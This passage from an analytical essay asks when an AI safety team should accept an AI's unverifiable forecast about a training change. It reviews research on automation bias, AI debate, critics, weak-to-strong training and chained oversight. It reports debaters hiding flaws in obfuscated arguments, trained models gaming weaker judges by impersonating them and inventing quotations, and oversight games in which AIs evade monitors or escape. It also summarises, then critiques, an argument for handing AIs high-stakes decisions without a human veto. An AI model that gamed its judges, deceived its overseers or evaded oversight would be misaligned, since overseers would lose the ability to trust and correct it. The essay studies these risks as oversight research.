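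The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used narrow systems, but they still complicate the argument for deferring. Premise 1 describes an AI that outperforms its overseers, and in the experiments human involvement tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was the stronger performer. This favors simply accepting the AI's answers inside its demonstrated domain. In a new domain, nobody knows which row of the table applies. If the AI's ability hasn't carried over, the team may be more accurate than the AI and should keep using its own judgment, but after months in which overruling the AI was usually a mistake, the team will have learned to defer.

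### What displayed reasoning does to trust

Many AI systems show a chain of reasoning, or a summary of one, before they answer. A safety team might hope to read it to decide when to defer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people judge AI answers they can't verify. High school graduates judged an AI's solutions to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Half of the solutions were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

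| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the AI's full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. It therefore helped them tell the two apart, although the paper describes displayed reasoning as persuasive but not informative. A one-sided argument written afterwards led people to accept more right and wrong answers alike. People shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

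Even the people who saw the full reasoning accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The harm this does depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right 95% of the time, about 96% of the answers such a reader accepts will be right. In a domain where the AI is right half the time, that falls to 58% if the reader still accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates.

People judged answers less accurately when they felt they had understood the reasoning. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

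People notice some flaws in AI reasoning much less often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about a moral situation, along with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of the chains of reasoning that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that skipped an important step and 16% of those that were sound. A confident tone reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39%, but it didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the AI whether or not its reasoning was sound.

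Skipped steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that AI models produced without interference, and AI models asked to find the flaws missed them too. In the honesty forecast, the skipped step might be the assumption that short tests predict a year of work. A manager who wanted to go ahead would be the least likely to notice it.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, suggest why this encourages deference. They argue that text that reads like someone thinking makes an AI seem like something that could be entrusted with a judgment, and a reputation for superior intelligence makes it seem worth trusting. People are then more likely to make the inference in premise 2, from success at a narrow task to broad competence. They report no experiment of their own, and they accept that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference.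 But if they are right, overseers will tend to assume premise 2 before anyone has given them a reason to.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that found people rely less on an AI's wrong advice if they have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the best-known experiment, *To trust or to think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a busy team might drop the practice. Answering first would take the safety team little effort relative to the importance of the honesty forecast. It would also preserve the team's own view, which the team needs in order to weigh it against the AI's.

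*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Otherwise, they can increase it. A proof is the ideal case, and a forecast about the next year is close to the worst. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Showing sources, or inconsistencies in the AI's answer, made people rely less on the wrong ones.

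Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the AI's confidence. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores adjusted people's trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

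Bo and colleagues (cited by Palod and colleagues) tested several interventions on people using language models. The interventions reduced over-reliance but did not make people better at relying on the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong.

Most of these remedies change how much people defer, but a safety team needs to change which answers it defers to. To do that, it needs evidence that differs between good and bad answers, which the bird-watchers had and the readers of hotel reviews lacked.

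### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard or override that output.

This duty has not taken effect. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation that came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

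The Act's high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so the duty may not apply to a safety team that asks an AI about its company's next model. Where it does apply, a company might try to comply by warning its staff about automation bias, but a similar warning in Skitka's second experiment did not reduce errors of omission.

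## Oversight methods that depend on well-placed trust

In many of those experiments, people misjudged when to rely on a machine because they couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Scalable oversight methods try to help people tell the difference. The safety team could have a second AI argue against the claim that the training change is harmless. The team could also split the question into parts that its members can check, or train a stronger model on their best guesses.

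Each method still requires the team to trust something. Supporters reply that the team can reject a false claim about a subject it doesn't know, as long as someone can trace the falsehood to a step the team can judge. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on will rest on something a person fully understood, in which case "we're not deferring much to the model itself".

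### How debate should work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs to argue in front of a human judge:

1. Two AIs receive a question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, and the process repeats with many other questions.

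Honesty should win a debate because a liar has to defend every part of a false story against an opponent who only has to expose one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while another AI reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which uses a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

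Debate can save the judge a lot of work. If each exchange halves the part of the argument in dispute, 20 exchanges reduce a million steps to one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very little can be enough, even for complex problems. Irving and colleagues also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A weak classifier that saw only six pixels of each image was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% when competing AIs chose the pixels.

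If this worked on the honesty forecast, the team would have much less reason to defer. But the team would still have to trust that the opponent can find the flaw in a false argument, that the two AIs are not cooperating to deceive it, and that it can judge the last step correctly.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument so long that nobody could find the fatal error in it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

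Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with an enormous number that is known not to be prime but is very hard to factor. The dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without factoring the number. They doubt that this trick would fool a judge, but they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they studied.

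Their method is to pick a relevant claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. After ten such claims, a debater with a wrong answer has relied on about five false claims and may not know which ones.

A judge can't reliably find a single flawed step in a long argument by sampling. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 at random gives a 2% chance of finding it. Distrusting every long argument doesn't work either, because honest arguments can also be long. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 necessary steps, with independent errors, should be only 37% sure of the conclusion.

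Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with this. In their protocol, one AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose the prover argues that the training change is harmless and hides an error so well that even the prover can't find it. The estimator can assign low probabilities to many of the claims, and because the prover can't show which are unreasonable, the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

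They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The 100-step argument above is unstable because raising the judge's confidence in each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise confidence in the conclusion from 37% to 90%.

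If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. The safety team would therefore give up some harmless changes to avoid approving a harmful one based on an argument nobody can check. That trade-off is sensible if a dishonest successor would be much worse than a delay.

The proof covers questions that have an argument whose every step a person could verify, and it assumes the person judges those steps correctly. The honesty forecast may not be such a question. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained from seeing many examples. An AI might have a good sense of which training changes cause trouble, much as an experienced doctor can sense which patients are about to get worse, but have no argument that a judge could follow.

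*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for judges who make mistakes, but its guarantees require limits on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A team could measure both rates for code by planting bugs, but it can't plant false year-long forecasts because it doesn't yet know which forecasts are false.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

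Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

Early debate results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar setting in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that in consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants but were right less often.

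*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AIs as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. The safety team is in that position, because neither AI has a document showing how honest the next model will be.

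Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics they knew little about. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of up to 100 words.

People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So debate helped people who had started out misinformed, but left them only about eight points above a coin flip. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Of the verdicts that people were at least 85% sure of, 75% were right, but these made up barely a quarter of the total. None of these accuracy rates would be high enough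 for a company that wants to be 95% sure.

Debate was less reliable when weaker AIs replaced people as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Judges also respond to how debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to make an early claim stick in the judge's mind. They did this for both true and false accusations. The changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

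The study used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a random rhetorical trick would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win also selects for tricks that sway the judge, over far more attempts. The tricks might cancel out if both debaters used them equally well, but the study didn't test this.

### When a critic helps

Debate seems to help when one AI knows something useful and the judge checks that AI's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and argued for it. In some trials, a critic (the same model in another role) said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right.

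The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
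| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points.)

In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also stopped checking and summarized the critic's opinion as testimony, much as people check less when a machine offers an answer. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a judge gains nothing from a critic who knows no more than the judge.

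Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before using debate. The test requires solutions that researchers already know to be right or wrong, so the safety team can't run it on honesty forecasts. The team could run it on code, but would then have to apply premise 2 to the critic, assuming that a critic who is good at finding bugs is also good at finding reasons why a model might become dishonest.

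### Training an AI through debate

Developers could also use debate to train an AI to be honest, and then ask it questions without holding a debate each time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested part of this idea on mathematics problems. They trained one AI to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions were right. The AI learned to exploit the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

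When the researchers added a critic and trained both roles together, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without a critic, it peaked at 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because in a domain without known answers nobody could see when accuracy had started to fall.

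But the critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and easily swayed the judge. A critic trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. Truth had some advantage in these debates, but only under rules the researchers had adjusted by comparing verdicts with known answers. The researchers leave open whether the benefits extend to questions without verifiable answers.

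*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) gives four conditions that must hold for debate training to show that an AI is safe to use for research inside an AI company. The AI must have become good at debate, its skill at debate must mean that it is mostly honest, its honesty must not decline much in use, and the work must tolerate some errors. A decision about how to train the next model can tolerate few errors, so an AI that met the other three conditions might still not be honest or accurate enough for the team to accept its word.

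### Assisted evaluation and splitting the task

In AI-assisted evaluation, one AI produces an answer, an assistant points out possible flaws, and a person decides. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. They also cite earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

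The team doesn't have to trust the assistant about a reported flaw if someone can check it. For example, if the assistant says that the new training data reward vague answers, someone can open the files and look. But when the assistant reports no flaws, the team has to trust it. In one experiment that Elasky and colleagues cite, larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticize, so a better assistant doesn't guarantee that fewer flaws go unnoticed.

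Task decomposition tries to make every part of an answer small enough to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into subtasks that someone can complete in a manageable time. Iterated amplification automates this. A person answers questions with help from several copies of an AI that handle the parts, and a new AI learns to imitate the whole group. Copies of the new AI then help with harder questions.

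The team might divide its question like this:

- What behavior do the new training examples reward?
- How did earlier models respond to similar examples?
- How honest is a small model trained on them?
- Does honesty in short tests predict honesty over a year of work?

The team can check the answers to the first three questions. The fourth is almost as hard as the original question, so decomposition shows where the team would have to defer but doesn't remove the need to. This is still useful because the team might learn that the AI's reassurance depends on one assumption about short tests, which is easier to discuss than the claim that "the change is harmless".

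The team also has to trust the division into questions. If nobody asks whether the next model will have new opportunities to lie, correct answers to all four questions can still support a wrong conclusion. Small errors also add up, as they do in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano think that obfuscated arguments limit decomposition as well as debate, because one bad part can go unnoticed among thousands.

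### Training a strong model on weak judgments

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model learns from the labels. No one has to check the stronger model's final answers. Burns and colleagues introduced these experiments in 2023, with weaker AIs standing in for human supervisors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) recounts that the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors.

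Suppose a team labels 1,000 past training changes as harmless or harmful, gets 200 wrong, and trains a strong model on the labels. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them. Classifying every change correctly would match 800 labels, and the model can't easily find a rule that matches more. It may therefore learn to tell harmful changes from harmless ones, especially if it already knows a lot about training.

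Now suppose all 200 mistakes have one cause, such as the team's habit of calling a model honest when it leaves out unwelcome facts. The rule "say what the team would say" matches all 1,000 labels, so training rewards the model for learning the team's mistake. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives sycophancy as a typical example of an error learned this way. It proposes describing the real evaluator to the model during training, flaws included, and then describing an ideal evaluator when people use the model. This would require the team to know its own flaws well enough to describe them.

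Other work also finds that shared errors are the main danger. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that the method can fail when the supervisor and the training data are systematically biased, and proposes a remedy. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes a learner with data from one domain and weak labels from another, a setup close to the team's situation. In its mathematical framework, none of three common strategies reliably recovers the right answers, because both kinds of data are biased and mixing them doesn't generally cancel the biases.

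Using several supervisors may help. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model learns how much weight to give each of several weak models, and it usually gives the most to the best one without being told which that is. It starts with examples on which the weak models all agree. If every member of the safety team believed that short tests predict long-run honesty, their agreement would mislead the strong model from the start.

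Of all these methods, weak-to-strong training reduces deference least. The team hopes the trained model has learned to ignore the team's mistakes, but it can't check the model's forecast. If the model disagrees with the team, it may have avoided one of the team's errors or made one of its own.

### Testing a method by sandwiching

Researchers need a way to test an oversight method before anyone depends on it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task on which an AI knows more than ordinary people but does worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and experts score the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get an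 AI to give only sound medical advice, and doctors would then judge how well they did.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people just chatted with an AI and answer keys replaced experts. One group answered exam questions on many subjects, and the other had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
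| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, which combinations of people and machines often fail to do. Participants who read the stories could ask the AI for a quotation and look it up, while others asked the same question in several ways to see whether the answers were consistent. Participants found the AI more helpful with facts than with interpretation.

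They also accepted some false claims that sounded plausible. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Each group had only four people, after the researchers excluded one person from each who did very well without the AI. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the AI worked, but the safety team would get no such feedback for a year.

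Sandwiching can only test a method where somebody already knows the answers. If 50 sandwiching experiments in medicine, law and programming all succeeded, they would be good evidence that the method works in subjects with experts. But there are no experts on how honest a model stays over a year of work, so the team would have to assume that both the method's success and the AI's ability carry over. A method tested in many varied subjects still deserves more confidence than one tested only on code, because it is less likely to depend on something peculiar to one subject.

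*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that when an AI trained with one of these methods does something that looks wrong, its overseers have to decide whether the method has failed or they have failed to understand. Trusting the method completely would mean ignoring a possible sign that it has failed, but overruling the AI whenever it looks wrong would mean relying on the same human judgment the method was meant to improve.

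### Handing oversight to a chain of AIs

If people can't judge a very capable AI, they could have a weaker AI they trust oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee one stronger still. This method fails if oversight fails at any step, so the whole chain can be much less reliable than any single step.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains would work. They had AIs play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in 11. For an AI 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated these success rates with the best number of links:

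| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the liar in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, at 51.7%, but this is almost no success because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. The estimates fell further when the AIs being overseen were stronger. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters didn't become harder to judge. Engels and colleagues used models that are now old and told them to be deceptive, so the figures may not describe current systems.

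When a team uses a chain of AIs, each judging the honesty of a more capable one, it relies on the first AI and every handover after it instead of trusting the most capable AI directly. This helps if the team has good evidence about the first AI and the capability gaps between successive AIs are small. But if the first AI has been tested only on code, the team can't be sure it judges honesty well, and every later verdict is subject to the same uncertainty.

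### Whether the team can judge the last step

Suppose the team holds a debate on the honesty forecast. One AI says the training change is harmless, and the other says the new examples reward vague answers. When the first denies this, the second cites 40 examples. A team member reads them and sees that the second AI is right. The team has rejected the first AI's argument without knowing how to forecast honesty, as supporters of debate promise.

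In another debate, both AIs agree about the examples, but one says that models that pass short honesty tests usually stay honest at work, and the other says that they often don't. The team can't settle this by opening a file or looking up a version number. It can listen to more arguments, but it may end up believing whichever AI argues better.

Debate and AI critics are therefore more useful for finding reasons to reject the change than for showing that it is safe. A critic may find no problems simply because it is a copy of the first AI and has the same blind spots.

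If the critic finds no flaw in a change, how confident the team should be that the change is harmless depends on how often the critic catches harmful ones. Suppose the team starts out 70% confident, and the critic never produces a convincing flaw in a harmless change. If the critic finds a convincing flaw in 60% of harmful changes, finding none should raise the team's confidence to 85%. To raise it to 95%, the critic would have to catch about 88% of harmful changes. Nobody has measured that rate for changes that make a model less honest over a year of work, and a critic that finds 88% of planted bugs might find far fewer of these changes.

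## When acting on an unverified answer is justified

A safety team that has searched for flaws in the training change and found none might be 85% sure that the change is harmless. Whether the company should then go ahead depends on what it would gain if the AI is right and lose if the AI is wrong. So Premise 5, that acting on the answer is better than the alternatives, can be false even if the team is right to believe the AI.

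### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the change is harmless. Going ahead gains G if it is harmless and loses L if it isn't, and doing nothing leaves everything as it was. The expected result of going ahead is

> p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is better than doing nothing only when

> p > L / (L + G)

If the loss L is nine times the gain G, the threshold for acting is 90% confidence. A company that requires 95% confidence is treating a less honest model as 19 times as bad as the change is good. If the team is 85% confident, it should go ahead only if the loss would be less than about 5.7 times the gain.

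The p in this formula is the team's own estimate, not the AI's stated confidence. It allows for the chance that the AI's ability hasn't carried over to the new domain or that its answer isn't honest.

Doctors face the same problem when they treat patients who may not have the disease. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out thresholds for these decisions. The thresholds vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

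L and G are often hard to quantify. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) suggest working backwards from the probability to the ratio of L to G at which the decision would change. They describe a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing any. Giving her antibiotics now makes sense only if failing to treat her when she needs it would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and they judge that it wouldn't be. A safety team that is 74% sure of the AI's answer can ask whether a less honest model would be more than about three times as bad as the change would be good. It probably would, since that model would help assess its successor, so the team can hold off without calculating L and G more exactly.

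### When doing nothing is also costly

The present training method may also have faults. Suppose that going ahead would still gain 1 unit if the AI is right and lose 9 if it is wrong, but that keeping the present method would lose 2 units either way. Going ahead is then 3 units better than keeping the present method if the AI is right and 7 units worse if it is wrong, so the probability of the AI being right that would justify going ahead falls from 9/10 to 7/10.

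| Cost of doing nothing | Gain if the AI is right | Loss if it is wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 70% |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 40% |

A manager who wants the change can therefore justify it by exaggerating how bad things are now. The team should estimate the gains and losses before it hears the AI's forecast, and preferably without the AI's help. If the AI also supplies these estimates, the team is deferring to it both on the forecast and on whether the forecast justifies the change.

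Pauker and Kassirer's rule also covers a doctor who can order a test. The doctor withholds treatment when the disease is unlikely enough, treats at once when it is likely enough, and tests in between. The safety team could do the same with a trial on a small internal model. Suppose the trial reduces the net gain by 0.1 units, catches 60% of harmful changes and never flags a harmless one. With the original gain of 1 and loss of 9, the team should do nothing if the probability that the change is harmless is below 80%, run the trial between 80% and 98%, and make the change without a trial above 98%. At 85%, the trial makes it worth pursuing a change the team would otherwise reject, and at 95% the trial is still worth running.

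### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a landowner who could turn a forest into farmland. The landowner knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest is irreversible, while waiting keeps both choices open. Economists call the expected gain from waiting for information the quasi-option value.

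The same reasoning can justify waiting even when the team's confidence is above the threshold for acting. Suppose the team is 95% sure that a change is harmless, with a gain of 1 if it is right and an irreversible loss of 9 if it is wrong. Going ahead now is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. If waiting a year would settle the question but lose 30% of the benefit, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The team would have to be about 97% sure to justify going ahead immediately, compared with 90% if waiting were not an option.

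If the company could notice the harm early and undo it, so that a mistake lost only 1 unit, going ahead now would be worth 0.90, more than waiting. Keeping the old model and its training data makes a change easier to undo, but the company must first notice that something is wrong, which could take a year.

Waiting helps only if the team learns something meanwhile. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the original argument for postponement assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone went ahead. That assumption suits some questions better than it suits the honesty forecast. If the company shelves the plan for a year, it will learn very little about the effects of the change, because no model will have been trained that way. It would learn more by training a small internal model that way and watching it for a year, though a larger model might behave differently.

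Delay can also do lasting damage. The OECD notes that the world keeps warming while governments wait for better climate science. The value of waiting also varies from case to case. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered much less than valuing the forests properly in the first place. Similarly, if a team has badly misjudged how harmful a less honest model would be, carefully calculating when to act won't correct that mistake.

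A team can learn much more about its AI from many small, reversible decisions than from one large decision. Suppose the team thinks the AI is equally likely to be 95% or 60% accurate. If it makes one large decision on the AI's advice and the decision turns out well, the team should be only 61% sure that the AI is 95% accurate. If it makes 50 small decisions on the AI's advice and 48 turn out well, it can be practically certain, because an AI that is right 60% of the time would almost never do so well. But this evidence applies most directly to other small decisions with quick results. A deceptive AI might also give good advice until an important decision came up.

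### When thousands of decisions share one mistake

The threshold treats each decision separately, which is a mistake when the same model advises on all of them. Say a company makes 1,000 decisions on its AI's advice, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about 100 decisions will be wrong, almost certainly between 70 and 130. But if every decision depends on one assumption, for example that short honesty tests predict behavior at work, there may be a 90% chance that all 1,000 are right and a 10% chance that all are wrong.

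The average number of mistakes is the same, but the consequences may not be. Suppose each good decision gains 1 unit and each bad one loses 5, so that a single decision is worth making if its chance of being good is above 83%. Suppose also that the company loses an extra 20,000 units if more than half the decisions go wrong together, because nobody could repair so much damage at once. The company can then expect to gain 400 units if errors are independent, but to lose 1,600 if the decisions share an error. Each decision passes the 83% threshold in both cases, so someone who reviewed them one at a time would approve them all.

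Using models from several companies reduces this risk only if their mistakes differ. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favored inaction over action in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". Those models are now old, but the example shows how models from different developers can share an error. A team that asked three such models "Will this change make the model less honest?" might get three reassuring answers partly because of the question's wording. The team should also ask the reverse question, whether the model will stay as honest as before.

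One advantage of shared errors is that finding the mistake in one decision can reveal it in all the others. This helps only if the company has recorded which decisions relied on the AI and can still reverse them.

### The case for deferring despite the uncertainty

Refusing to defer means giving up every good answer that nobody can check. If a mistake would do no more harm than a success would do good, a team that turned down 100 changes, each with a 74% chance of being harmless, would on average give up the benefit of at least 48 successful changes (74 successes minus 26 mistakes).

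*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post for the research organization Forethought, goes much further than this. It argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions because AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. Human societies have long made serious moral errors, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. For instance, people might neglect the interests of vast numbers of digital minds even if an AI advised them not to.

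On this view, people shouldn't keep a veto either. Bentham's Bulldog compares one to letting a rank amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. That would certainly make Carlsen play worse, but a chess player has to make some move, while a company can often leave things alone. Suppose an AI recommends 100 changes, of which 90 are good, and a mediocre reviewer blocks five of the ten bad ones but also 18 of the good ones. If each good change adds one point and each bad change subtracts one, the reviewer lowers the total from 80 to 67. If each bad change subtracts nine, the reviewer raises the total from 0 to 27. So a veto by someone less accurate than the AI can still be worth having when mistakes are very harmful and doing nothing does little harm.

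Competition makes it harder to refuse. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, expects strong economic pressure to give AIs more authority, because companies run by AIs could operate much faster than those run by people. A safety team might also reason that a rival will make the same training change anyway. If the rival's model would cause 6 of the 9 units of harm regardless, going ahead adds only 3, and the confidence the team needs drops from 90% to 75%. But the rival can reason the same way, and then both companies go ahead with less confidence than either would have accepted alone. An agreement to wait would serve them better, if each could check that the other was keeping it.

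The best argument for deferring is that human judgment may be no better verified. Nobody has scored the safety team's own year-long honesty forecasts, so the team can't reject the AI's forecast for lacking a record and then rely on its own. It can use the worked estimate of who is right in a disagreement to decide which forecast to prefer. But the lack of a human record isn't a reason to go ahead, because 70% confidence would fall short of the threshold even if the team had reached the reassuring answer itself. The present training method does have some record, because people have seen how models trained that way behave.

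Bentham's Bulldog proposes a handover only after certain conditions are met. These include strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and success with low-stakes decisions, such as running a company. The honesty forecast would come before most of this evidence exists. Even running a company well would mostly show that an AI can manage work whose results people can see.

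### Accountability, skill and taking authority back

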